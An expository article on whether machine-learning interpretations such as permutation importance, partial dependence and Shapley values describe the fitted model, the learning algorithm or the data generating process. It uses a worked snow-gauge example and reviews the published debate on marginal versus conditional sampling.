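# What an interpretation of a machine learning model is about: the fitted model, the learning algorithm or the data generating process

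## Three things an interpretation can be about

A machine learning model is a function that takes a set of measurements, called features, and returns a prediction, such as the price of a house or the flow of a river next spring. A training procedure fits the function to past cases in which both the features and the outcome are recorded. The result is often so complex that its internal numbers mean little to the people who use it. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, also called explainable AI, try to describe such models in terms a person can follow. They typically produce short statements, for example that income is the most important feature, or that predicted risk rises with age until about sixty and then levels off.

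Statements like these can be claims about quite different things, as two examples in Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* show. When a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, the applicant needs a reason in order to contest the decision. That reason has to be true of the bank's model, even if it is false of borrowers in general. In the other example, researchers fitted a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to the almond yields of orchards to learn how yield is related to fertiliser and other conditions. A finding that was true of the forest but not of the orchards would have misled them.

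An interpretation can also be about the learning algorithm, which falls between the other two. A company that trains its model from scratch every month has little reason to study this month's version closely. It would like to know which features its training procedure tends to pick up.

The target of an interpretation is what the interpretation is about. In the loan case the target is one fitted model, in the monthly case it is the learner (the whole training procedure), and in the orchard case it is the data generating process (the real-world process that produced the data). The same dataset can support a different answer for each target.

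### From the world to one fitted model

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, give a notation that keeps the three apart. The data generating process produces features $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ together with an outcome $Y$, and their joint probability distribution $P_{XY}$ represents it. A dataset $D_n$ consists of $n$ draws from that distribution. The learner $I$ turns the dataset into the fitted model $\hat f$:

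$$P_{XY} \;\longrightarrow\; D_n \;\overset{I}{\longrightarrow}\; \hat f$$

"Learner" includes the class of candidate functions, the settings, the routine that searches for a good fit, and any random numbers used along the way. The random numbers can matter a good deal. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) reports training a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data, each giving a different picture of the data.

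Both arrows therefore involve chance. Another sample from the same data generating process, or another random seed, would have given another function. So $\hat f$ is one draw from a distribution of models that the learner could have returned, which Molnar and colleagues call $F$.

We judge these functions by a loss $L(y, \hat y)$, the penalty for predicting $\hat y$ when the outcome is $y$. Squared error, $(y - \hat y)^2$, is the usual choice for numerical outcomes. The optimal predictor $f_0$ is the function of the features with the lowest expected loss. For squared error, it is the mean of the outcome given the features, $f_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. It depends on the distribution $P_{XY}$ and the loss, not on any dataset or learner, and is unknown outside simulations.

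### The measures

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's loss when random draws replace the values of one feature:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\big]$$

Here $X_{-j}$ stands for all features except the $j$-th, and $\tilde X_j$ is the random replacement. If the predictions get much worse, the model was getting a lot out of that feature. Nothing in the formula requires training the model again. (Some authors divide the two losses where others subtract them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the ratio, which they call "model reliance" precisely because it describes how much a given model relies on a feature.)

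The replacement values have to come from somewhere, and there are two standard sources. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, define them as follows. Marginal sampling draws the new value from the feature's own distribution without regard to anything else about the case:

$$\tilde X_j \sim P(X_j), \quad \tilde X_j \text{ independent of } (X_{-j}, Y)$$

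In practice this amounts to shuffling one column of the data table. Conditional sampling draws a value that fits the case's other features:

$$\tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j}), \quad \tilde X_j \text{ independent of } Y \text{ given } X_{-j}$$

Marginal and conditional sampling give different results when features depend on each other. Molnar and colleagues point out that marginal sampling from a table of people's heights and weights can produce a person two metres tall who weighs four kilograms. Conditional sampling would draw a weight that suits the height. Researchers have long disputed which method is right, and the question of what the interpretation is about plays a large part in that dispute.

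Partial dependence describes the shape of an effect. It is the model's average prediction as a function of one feature, with the other features varying at random:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x; f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x, \tilde X_{-j})\big]$$

The other features can again follow their marginal distribution, $P(X_{-j})$, or their distribution among cases where the $j$-th feature really equals $x$, $P(X_{-j} \mid X_j = x)$. A partial dependence plot shows this function over a range of $x$.

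Shapley values deal with a single prediction. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. In machine learning the members are features, and a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all orders in which the features can be revealed:

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{p!} \sum_{R} \Big[ v\big(S^R_j \cup \{j\}\big) - v\big(S^R_j\big) \Big]$$

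The sum runs over all $p!$ orders $R$, and $S^R_j$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in $R$. The function $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Values for the unknown features come from either marginal sampling, which gives $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$, or conditional sampling, which gives $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the resulting Shapley values interventional and observational, respectively. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j$ and feature means $\mu_j$, they give the interventional value as $\phi_j = \beta_j (x_j - \mu_j)$.

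All of these formulas accept any function $f$, and that is what makes the target so easy to lose from view. One can put in the fitted model, or put in every model the learner might return and average the results, or (in principle) put in the optimal predictor. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, have a compact way to write this for any measure $\Psi$. Adapted to the symbols above, the three quantities are

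$$\Psi(\hat f), \qquad \mathbb{E}_F\big[\Psi(\hat f)\big], \qquad \Psi(f_0)$$

for the model, the learner and the data generating process. Each is an estimand, that is, an exactly defined quantity at which a calculation can aim.

### One measure, three answers

A small example has all three in it. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be snow depth at two neighbouring mountain stations, scaled so that both have mean zero and variance one. They are jointly normal with correlation 0.9. The river's spring flow follows the first station exactly, apart from independent noise with variance 0.25:

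$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = 0.25$$

The learner uses a crude rule, keeping whichever station seems to predict better in its sample and dropping the other. Suppose it keeps $X_1$ in 70% of samples, with coefficient 1, and $X_2$ in 30%, with coefficient 0.9, which is the best coefficient when only the second station is available. This split is stipulated, since with these variances $X_2$ would predict better that often only in samples of a handful of cases. Real coefficients would also vary from sample to sample, but leaving that out keeps the arithmetic short. In the sample actually collected, $X_2$ predicted better, so the fitted model is $\hat f(x) = 0.9\,x_2$.

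Take squared error and marginal sampling, and consider any model $f(x) = b\,x_j$ that multiplies one feature by a coefficient $b$. Its loss before the replacement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - bX_j)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + b^2 - 2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_j)$$

A marginal draw $\tilde X_j$ has no covariance with $Y$, so after the replacement the last term vanishes and the loss is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) + b^2$. The permutation importance is the difference:

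$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = 2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_j)$$

The feature that the model leaves out has importance zero, since shuffling it changes no prediction.

The variance of $Y$ is 1.25, and its covariance is 1 with $X_1$ and 0.9 with $X_2$. For this model, the loss rises from 0.44 to 2.06 when $X_2$ is randomized, an increase of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.62$, so its importances for $(X_1, X_2)$ are $(0,\ 1.62)$.

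When the learner keeps $X_1$ instead, the loss rises from 0.25 to 2.25, so the importances are $(2.00,\ 0)$. The learner's average importances over samples are $0.7 \times 2.00 = 1.40$ for the first station and $0.3 \times 1.62 \approx 0.49$ for the second.

The optimal predictor is $f_0(x) = x_1$, because the second station's reading adds no information about the flow once the first is known. The importances for $f_0$ are $(2.00,\ 0)$.

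| Target | Importance of $X_1$ | Importance of $X_2$ | Slope of partial dependence on $X_1$ | Slope of partial dependence on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model, $0.9\,x_2$ | 0 | 1.62 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Learner, average over samples | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| Data generating process, $f_0(x) = x_1$ | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two right-hand columns repeat the exercise with partial dependence, which is a straight line for each of these functions. By the closed form for linear models, the values in these columns are also the interventional Shapley values for a day when both stations read one unit above average. The split is therefore not specific to permutation importance.

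All three rows are correct. The forecasts come from the model at hand, so a technician deciding which snow gauge to repair first should go to the second station; the first could fail without changing the forecasts. An agency about to run the same procedure in many similar river basins should expect most of its models to depend on the first station and a fair number to depend on the second. A hydrologist asking where the information about the river lies should answer that it is all in the first station, but would wrongly name the second if they relied on the model at hand.

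The learner's row, with importances of 1.40 and 0.49, describes a tendency across samples. No single model that this learner returns has those importances, since each has either $(2.00,\ 0)$ or $(0,\ 1.62)$. An averaged model would not have them either. Averaging the predictions first gives the function $0.7\,x_1 + 0.27\,x_2$, which has permutation importances of about 1.06 and 0.15.

Golchian and Wright, following Molnar and colleagues, split the distance between a fitted model's answer and the answer for the data generating process into two parts:

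$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[(\Psi(\hat f) - \Psi(f_0))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_F[\Psi(\hat f)] - \Psi(f_0)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_F\big[\Psi(\hat f)\big]$$

The first part is squared bias, the squared gap between the learner's average and the optimal predictor. The second is the learner variance, the spread of single models around the learner's average. For the first station's importance, the bias is $1.40 - 2.00 = -0.60$, which squares to 0.36, and the variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 2.00^2 = 0.84$. Most of the expected squared error of 1.20 therefore comes from which sample was drawn. A single fitted model reveals neither part, and retraining on fresh or resampled data can reveal the variance but not the bias.

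Conditional sampling changes the importances, but they still differ between the three targets. A second-station reading sampled conditional on the first station's reading predicts $Y$ as well as the real one, because $X_2$ contains no information about $Y$ beyond what $X_1$ contains. The importances become $(0,\ 0)$ for the model at hand, about $(0.27,\ 0)$ for the learner, and $(0.38,\ 0)$ for the optimal predictor. The choice of sampling is separate from the choice of target, although some authors argue that one determines the other.

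Two importance analyses with the same target can also disagree because they measure different things. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who fits a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals to learn about the data generating process. Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out importance (the rise in loss when the model is trained again without the feature) rank the top features differently. Such conflicts can arise when a feature is informative on its own but redundant given the others. In their example, which is similar to the snow gauges, $Y$ equals $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$, so $X_2$ is associated with $Y$ but independent of it given $X_1$. This kind of conflict calls for a choice of measure, unlike the snow example, where the measure was the same throughout.

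A case similar to the snow gauges appeared in medical data decades ago. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron reexamined records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables, from which an earlier analysis had picked four as important for survival. They drew 500 bootstrap samples (new datasets made by sampling the old one with replacement) and repeated a similar selection on each. None of the four original variables was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and they concluded that nobody should take the original selection too seriously. Breiman later ran a random forest on the same records and found that two strongly correlated variables, numbers 12 and 17, stood out. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. Breiman concluded that the two are surrogates for each other, so when one looked important in a bootstrap sample, the other did not, which held down the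 count for both. One of the two appears in seven of the ten samples whose selections Diaconis and Efron printed. The instability was a property of the selection procedure and poor evidence that the patients' variables lacked information about survival.

### How the distinction came into the open

Breiman also gave the best-known early statement of the problem in the same 2001 article. In Breiman's estimate, nearly all statisticians at the time assumed that a simple equation had generated the data and then read scientific conclusions off its coefficients. Breiman attacked this habit, writing that when someone fits such a model and draws quantitative conclusions, "The conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." If the model emulates nature poorly, the conclusions may be wrong. Breiman called these points truisms and complained that enthusiasm for data models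 had led people to ignore them.

Breiman wanted interpretation to go beyond the model. The article names information about how nature works as one of the two goals of statistics, along with prediction, and recommends more accurate models as a better way to get that information. The remark describes a gap between the model and nature that Breiman hoped to narrow.

By 2020, researchers openly disagreed about whether Shapley values should use marginal or conditional sampling. In "True to the Model or True to the Data?", Chen and colleagues argued that the choice depends on the application. In their examples, a rejected borrower needs attributions that are true to the model, while a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response needs attributions that are true to the data.

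Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, calls the underlying problem "ambiguous fidelity". Everyone agrees that an explanation should be faithful, but few state what it should be faithful to. In Watson's example, a highly accurate program diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although he has no outward symptoms, and Jack and his doctor want to know why. Suppose that lowering the heart rate in Jack's record, and changing nothing else, makes the program withdraw the diagnosis. Then heart rate is responsible for the program's output, which anyone can check by running the program again with other inputs. But heart rate may be only a stand-in for some unmeasured process in Jack's body, in which case Jack and the doctor have learned little about why he is ill. This can happen even when the program's predictions are perfect. Which answer Jack needs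 depends on the reason for asking. Someone who suspects that the program discriminates by race is asking about the program, while a doctor who trusts it and hopes it has found an unknown biomarker is asking about biology.

Watson distinguishes the model from the system but does not treat the learner separately. Molnar and colleagues added the learner a year later. They observed that partial dependence and permutation importance were first used to describe a prediction function, with no theory connecting them to the data generating process, yet scientists were using them to draw conclusions about the world. They therefore defined three versions of each measure, as in the table above, and treated the calculation on a fitted model as an estimate of the version for the true function.

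The plainest statement is in the documentation of a piece of software. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, present a package for the statistical language R and distinguish three targets for an importance analysis, each with an estimand of its own. The analysis can concern one model that has already been fitted, the learner that turns out such models, or the data generating process, which the optimal predictor represents. A user of the package can aim at any of them. They are candid about the third. Since the optimal predictor is out of reach, the analyst has to approximate it with the strongest learner available, for example by searching over many classes of model and settings or by combining several models, and in practice the work then looks much like an analysis of a learner, only more expensive. (There is another approach, which defines a feature's importance directly from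 the population, as the rise in the lowest attainable loss when the feature is unavailable.)

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (November 2026) still found it necessary to point out in *FADO* that scientists often want to study the data generating process rather than a particular predictive model. Their comparison of common measures lists permutation importance as the "Predictive importance" of a feature "in a fitted model". They want to know what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the feature, and even the optimal predictor may be the wrong function to examine for that question.

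## The view that an interpretation describes the fitted model

When a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, each applicant's score comes from one fitted function. The score would be the same even if the training procedure usually produced quite different functions. A refused applicant therefore needs to know how this function behaves, as does anyone who wants to find a fault in the program or check it for discrimination. Chen and colleagues think most uses of explainable AI are meant to explain the model itself.

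On this view, an interpretation should explain the model's behaviour even where it doesn't match the world. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. In the fitted model, higher blood pressure lowers the predicted risk. This doesn't show that high blood pressure protects patients. But if an insurer used the model to price policies, the blood pressure coefficient would affect premiums, and an explanation adjusted to agree with medical knowledge would hide that.

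*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all records contain at least one error. A defendant with a mistyped record gets a score based on wrong information, and has to find out what the program did with the record as typed.

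European law also supports this view. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a dispute between a customer and the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must explain the actual result of its profiling even if it told the customer a different one. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the court thought it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, but that merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

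### Changing an input is an experiment on the program

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) made the main theoretical argument for this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They based it on the fact that "What if this input had been different?" is a question about an intervention. They were responding to SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, had defined the values by conditional sampling. Conditional draws are hard to compute, so the software approximated them with marginal draws, assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional draws better. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal draws were already the right method.

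Their argument starts from the difference between observing a value and setting it. A low barometer reading is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain. Suppose that a common cause $Z$ influences three features, which in turn influence an outcome. Someone who observes $X_1 = x_1$ also learns about $Z$, and through it about $X_2$ and $X_3$, so their expectation of the outcome shifts for reasons unrelated to the effect of $X_1$. Setting $X_1$ to $x_1$ instead removes the influence of $Z$ on $X_1$ and leaves the joint distribution of $X_2$ and $X_3$ unchanged. The notation for this in causal inference is $do(X_1 = x_1)$.

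Janzing and colleagues then separate a person's true attributes from the numbers that go into the program. Normally the two coincide. But anyone with access to the program can enter another income while the applicant's real income stays the same (a typing error does this by accident). The output $\hat Y = \hat f(X)$ depends only on the numbers entered. So if we set the inputs in a group $S$ and let the rest vary as they do in the population, the expected output is

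$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x_S, X_{-S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the function $v(S)$ that marginal sampling uses for Shapley values. This holds exactly, without assuming that the features are independent.

Causal claims usually require a good deal of background knowledge, but this one requires only the knowledge that a program's inputs cause its output, which is true by construction. The equation holds whether low income leads to debt, debt leads to low income, or illness causes both.

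An interpretation of the fitted model supports only a narrow claim, because $\hat Y$ is the program's output and not the repayment of a loan. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that attributions become causal claims about the world only under assumptions that users rarely state and that hold even more rarely.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, which add less than their argument does. They used linear functions, for which they could write down what they considered the correct attribution of each feature, and compared Shapley values from marginal and conditional sampling against it, first on simulated data and then on smartphone sensor records. Marginal sampling came closer. That result was hardly in doubt, because they had defined the correct attribution as the quantity that marginal sampling computes for a linear function, a definition that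 a defender of conditional sampling would dispute.

### A feature the model ignores gets zero

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state a condition that is hard to refuse if the fitted model is the target. They call it Dummy. If changing a feature never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features, then the feature gets zero:

$$f(x_j, x_{-j}) = f(x_j', x_{-j}) \ \text{ for all } x_j,\, x_j',\, x_{-j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_j = 0$$

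Marginal sampling satisfies Dummy and conditional sampling does not. Take the snow gauges again, with the fitted model $\hat f(x) = 0.9\,x_2$, on a day when both stations read one unit above average. Under marginal sampling the Shapley values are 0 for the first station and 0.9 for the second. Under conditional sampling, the first station's reading alone raises the expected forecast from 0 to 0.81, because the two stations have a correlation of 0.9. The second station's reading alone raises it to 0.9. Averaging over the two orders gives

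$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.81 + 0) = 0.405, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.90 + 0.09) = 0.495$$

Nearly half the credit goes to a gauge that one could unplug without changing a single forecast.

Users often justify Shapley values by a theorem that they are the only rule satisfying a short list of conditions, one of which is that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the theorem applies to the game $v$, not to the model $f$. The original game theory involved no distribution of features, but with conditional sampling $v$ depends on that distribution as well as on $f$, so a feature can affect $v$ without affecting $f$.

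They apply this to an audit of a lender whose model does not use a feature that the rules forbid. An auditor who relies on conditional Shapley values may still find a large attribution for that feature and wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares conditional and interventional Shapley values on prediction tasks from US census data, likewise describes interventional values as crediting only features that the model uses.

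Their own preferred method replaces the unknown features with those of one fixed comparison case, the baseline. It satisfies Dummy, and so does averaging over randomly drawn baselines, which is equivalent to marginal sampling. Choosing the baseline by hand can be useful. If a refused applicant is compared with someone of the same age, age gets no credit, and the explanation is limited to things the applicant could change, such as a missing diploma.

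The closed form for linear models, given earlier, takes only a step to derive. With intercept $\beta_0$, coefficients $\beta_k$ and feature means $\mu_k$,

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{k \in S} \beta_k x_k + \sum_{k \notin S} \beta_k \mu_k$$

Revealing feature $j$ replaces $\beta_j \mu_j$ with $\beta_j x_j$. This change is the same whichever features came before, so averaging it over the orders gives $\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$.

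Sundararajan and Najmi trained such a model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They used the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and it kept three of ten features. The coefficient was 399 for body mass index and 4.9 for blood pressure. A body mass index 0.05 above the mean, in the dataset's rescaled units, therefore adds about 20 points to a patient's prediction, and the average prediction is about 154. The same difference in blood pressure adds a quarter of a point. The seven dropped features add nothing, but conditional sampling gave them non-zero values.

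This view is attractive because anyone can check the formula's result against the coefficients, or by changing the input and running the model again. In a loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, resetting the features with the largest marginal values lowered the predicted risk of default the most. But the formula contains $\mu_j$, which comes from the population chosen for comparison and not from the model, so choosing the fitted model as the target still leaves other choices open. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves choices of this kind, and cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

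An attribution of zero does not show an auditor that the model ignores a feature. The Dummy property guarantees that an ignored feature gets zero, but a feature that gets zero for one applicant may matter a great deal for others, or may have effects that cancel. Even a model that never uses race can treat racial groups very differently through features correlated with race. Chen and colleagues count it in favour of conditional sampling that it can reveal such hidden dependence, though they concede that a plain correlation analysis can do so too. On the fitted-model view, whether the model uses race and whether race is correlated with the features it uses are separate facts, and it is better to report both than to combine them in one number.

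### The uncertainty that is left

With the model fixed, its training sample and random seed no longer contribute any uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating an average over a population from a limited number of test cases and random replacements. Molnar and colleagues give the standard error for permutation importance. For each of $n$ test cases that played no part in training, let $d_i$ be the rise in loss when random draws replace the feature's value, averaged over the draws. The estimated importance is the mean of the $d_i$, and its standard error is

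$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(d_i - \widehat{\mathrm{PFI}}\big)^2}$$

A confidence interval extends on either side by this amount times a quantile of the $t$-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The method needs a loss that one can compute case by case.

For the snow model, the true importance of the second station is 1.62. With one random replacement per case, the $d_i$ have a standard deviation of about 2.85, so a hundred independent test cases give a standard error of 0.28 and a 95% interval of roughly ±0.56. Ten thousand cases reduce the standard error to 0.028, and an auditor with enough test data can make it as small as they like.

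This tells us little about any other fit, as the first station shows. The model does not use that station, so every $d_i$ is exactly zero, and so are the estimate and its standard error, even with a handful of test cases. The zero-width interval is correct for this model, but the same learner, run on another sample, has a 70% chance of returning a model in which the station's importance is 2.00. Molnar and colleagues recommend such intervals when the focus is a fixed model, and warn against generalising from them to the data generating process.

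### Can an explanation be faithful without being the model?

Rudin's article is best known for attacking post-hoc explanations, which people add to a finished model that is too complex to follow directly. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

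A model built to explain another can closely match its predictions while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS depends on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

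Rudin also holds that an interpretation describes the fitted model. She defines an explanation as an account of how a model works, not how the world works. She objects to the usual methods, which she says fail to provide such an account.

The argument is strong against explanations that are themselves stand-in models, which is how Rudin defines the term. It is much weaker against permutation importance or marginal Shapley values, which do not imitate the model's predictions. A marginal Shapley value can be an exact fact about a model while leaving out most of what the model does, just as a country's average income can be correct even if few people earn that amount. It leaves out, for example, the internal steps that researchers studying circuits in neural networks try to trace. Rudin would call such results "summary statistics" of predictions, which seems a fair name. The COMPAS example supports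 the case for marginal sampling, which gives race an attribution of zero if the program does not use race. Outsiders could not run that check, however, because it requires access to the program.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that doctors can benefit from post-hoc explanations even though these only approximate a model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. In one experiment they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI system also highlighted the image regions behind its output. The radiologists followed the system more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict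 how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

The second experiment is better evidence because predicting the response to a changed input is the kind of understanding that Janzing and colleagues have in mind. The radiologists' gain shows that the highlighting was useful, but it could have helped simply by drawing attention to the right part of the lung, whether or not it described the model correctly. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made teams perform worse or made people defer more to the machine.

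An audit needs a stricter standard than usefulness in a team. Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention a manager who blames a lack of budget for rejecting a proposal but has another motive. The stated reason may be a good one, yet finding the money would not change the decision. In the same way, a borrower can act on an unfaithful explanation without changing the decision on the loan.

### What one explanation reveals about a complex function

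A faithful explanation can still be useless. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that one could "explain" a prediction by repeating it, which would be perfectly faithful. They ask instead whether an explanation of a single prediction narrows down what the function could be.

Suppose we know only that the model belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal F$, and that its prediction for a case $x_0$ is $f(x_0)$. Many functions in $\mathcal F$ make that prediction. Fewer make it and also have the same explanation at $x_0$. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the smaller set is also less complex, as measured by its Rademacher complexity, which is the ability of a set of functions $\mathcal G$ to fit random labels:

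$$R_n(\mathcal G) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal G} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Big]$$

Here each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the $x_i$ are random cases. If the explanation leaves this number unchanged, the remaining functions can still behave in almost any way on other cases.

They prove that common methods fail this test when the class is rich enough. For marginal Shapley values the reason is as follows. The values at $x_0$ depend on the function's overall mean and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A decision tree of unlimited depth can surround any finite set of other cases with tiny regions that share no feature value with $x_0$, and take any output there. It can therefore fit arbitrary labels and still have the required Shapley values. Restricting the class changes the result:

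| Explanation of one prediction | Uninformative if the function may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope in each feature at $x_0$) | any differentiable function with bounded output | the slopes are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| Marginal Shapley values | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| A case with the opposite decision | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function with bounded output | the tree's depth has a known limit |

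Developers can also add information to the explanation. They could guarantee that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of $x_0$, which makes gradients informative for any differentiable function with bounded slopes. Or they could supply the nearest case with the opposite decision, which implies that all closer cases get the same decision as $x_0$. Most software only searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision, so closer cases may also get that decision.

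One reply is that the applicant asked about one decision and doesn't want to reconstruct the function. Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods work by probing the model on other inputs, so we should learn something from their results about how the model behaves there. That is a reasonable demand for an auditor, who has to judge the treatment of many people, but it is less convincing for the applicant. Under their definition, "You would have got the loan with 3,000 euros more income" is uninformative if the model could be any deep tree, because it fixes the output at only one other point. Yet the statement is true, and the applicant can use it. It is also close to what the CJEU suggested telling people, whereas Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods are adequate under the EU's AI Act.

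The theorem is also narrower in practice than its title suggests, since every real tree has a finite depth and a developer can disclose it. How much disclosing the depth helps is unclear. The definition covers whether complexity falls, not by how much, and the proof for trees of depth $K$ uses at least $2^K$ sample cases, which is over a billion for a depth of 30. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work, but they say that collecting more explanations does not help if each one is uninformative. An auditor in that position would do better to run the model on a large sample of cases, or to use measures that average over a whole population, such as permutation importance, which the proof does not cover.

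## The view that an interpretation describes the learning algorithm

A fitted model is one of many that the same learning algorithm could have returned. If the algorithm usually ranks the features differently when trained on other samples from the same population, the fitted model's ranking is partly due to chance. People who want an interpretation to describe the learning algorithm want to know which findings would hold if it were trained on another sample. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ask how different a prediction would be if we collected a new dataset and trained the model again.

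A refused borrower has no use for an interpretation of the learning algorithm, since only one model scored the application. But often the question concerns many models. Suppose thirty hospitals are choosing between two training methods, and each will train a model on its own patients. They need to know whether a method tends to produce models that rely on a laboratory test that some of the hospitals rarely order. A close study of one pilot hospital's model could mislead the other twenty-nine.

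Researchers who publish a modelling pipeline are in a similar position, because readers will run it on their own data and get their own models. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), which concerns classifiers for eye-movement records, warns that the intervals reported for a pipeline are too narrow if the analyst resamples the participants but keeps the classifier's scores fixed when refitting would change them.

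De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) go further in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, where they hold that feature importance is "an artifact of the algorithm" and not a property of the system under study. Writing about models in public agencies, they want analysts to study the whole pipeline, from the choice of cohort to the frequency of retraining. Their main reason for calling importance an artifact is that a different algorithm gives a different ranking. This shows that importance depends on the learner, but not that it depends only on the learner. In the snow example, the learner's average importances were 1.40 and 0.49, and they would have been reversed if the river had followed the second station.

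### Averaging over refits

Molnar and colleagues turned this view into a procedure. Train the same learner $m$ times on different training sets, which gives the models $\hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_m$. Calculate the importance of a feature for each model, using only cases that this model has not seen, and take the average:

$$\overline{\mathrm{PFI}}_j = \frac1m \sum_{d=1}^m \widehat{\mathrm{PFI}}_j(\hat f_d)$$

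The learner-PFI and the learner-PD both estimate the learner's average, $\mathbb{E}_F[\Psi(\hat f)]$. The learner-PFI does this for permutation feature importance, and the learner-PD does it for partial dependence, at each value of $x$ separately.

An estimate $\hat\Psi(\hat f)$ from a single fitted model can miss the value for the data generating process through the learner's bias and the learner variance. It also has sampling error, since the analyst has only a limited number of test cases and random replacements. This adds a third term to the expected squared error:

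$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Psi(\hat f) \mid \hat f)\big]$$

For the first snow station, the squared bias was 0.36 and the learner variance was 0.84. With a hundred test cases and one replacement per case, sampling error adds about 0.07, and this is the only one of the three terms that a fixed-model standard error measures. Using ten thousand test cases would reduce the sampling error to 0.0007 but would not change the squared bias or the learner variance.

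Averaging over refits on fresh data reduces both the learner variance and the sampling error. With 15 refits, their sum falls from 0.91 to 0.06, which gives an interval of about ±0.53 around 1.40. Averaging does not change the bias. The importance for the optimal predictor is 2.00, just outside a typical interval, and more refits would narrow the interval and leave 2.00 further outside it.

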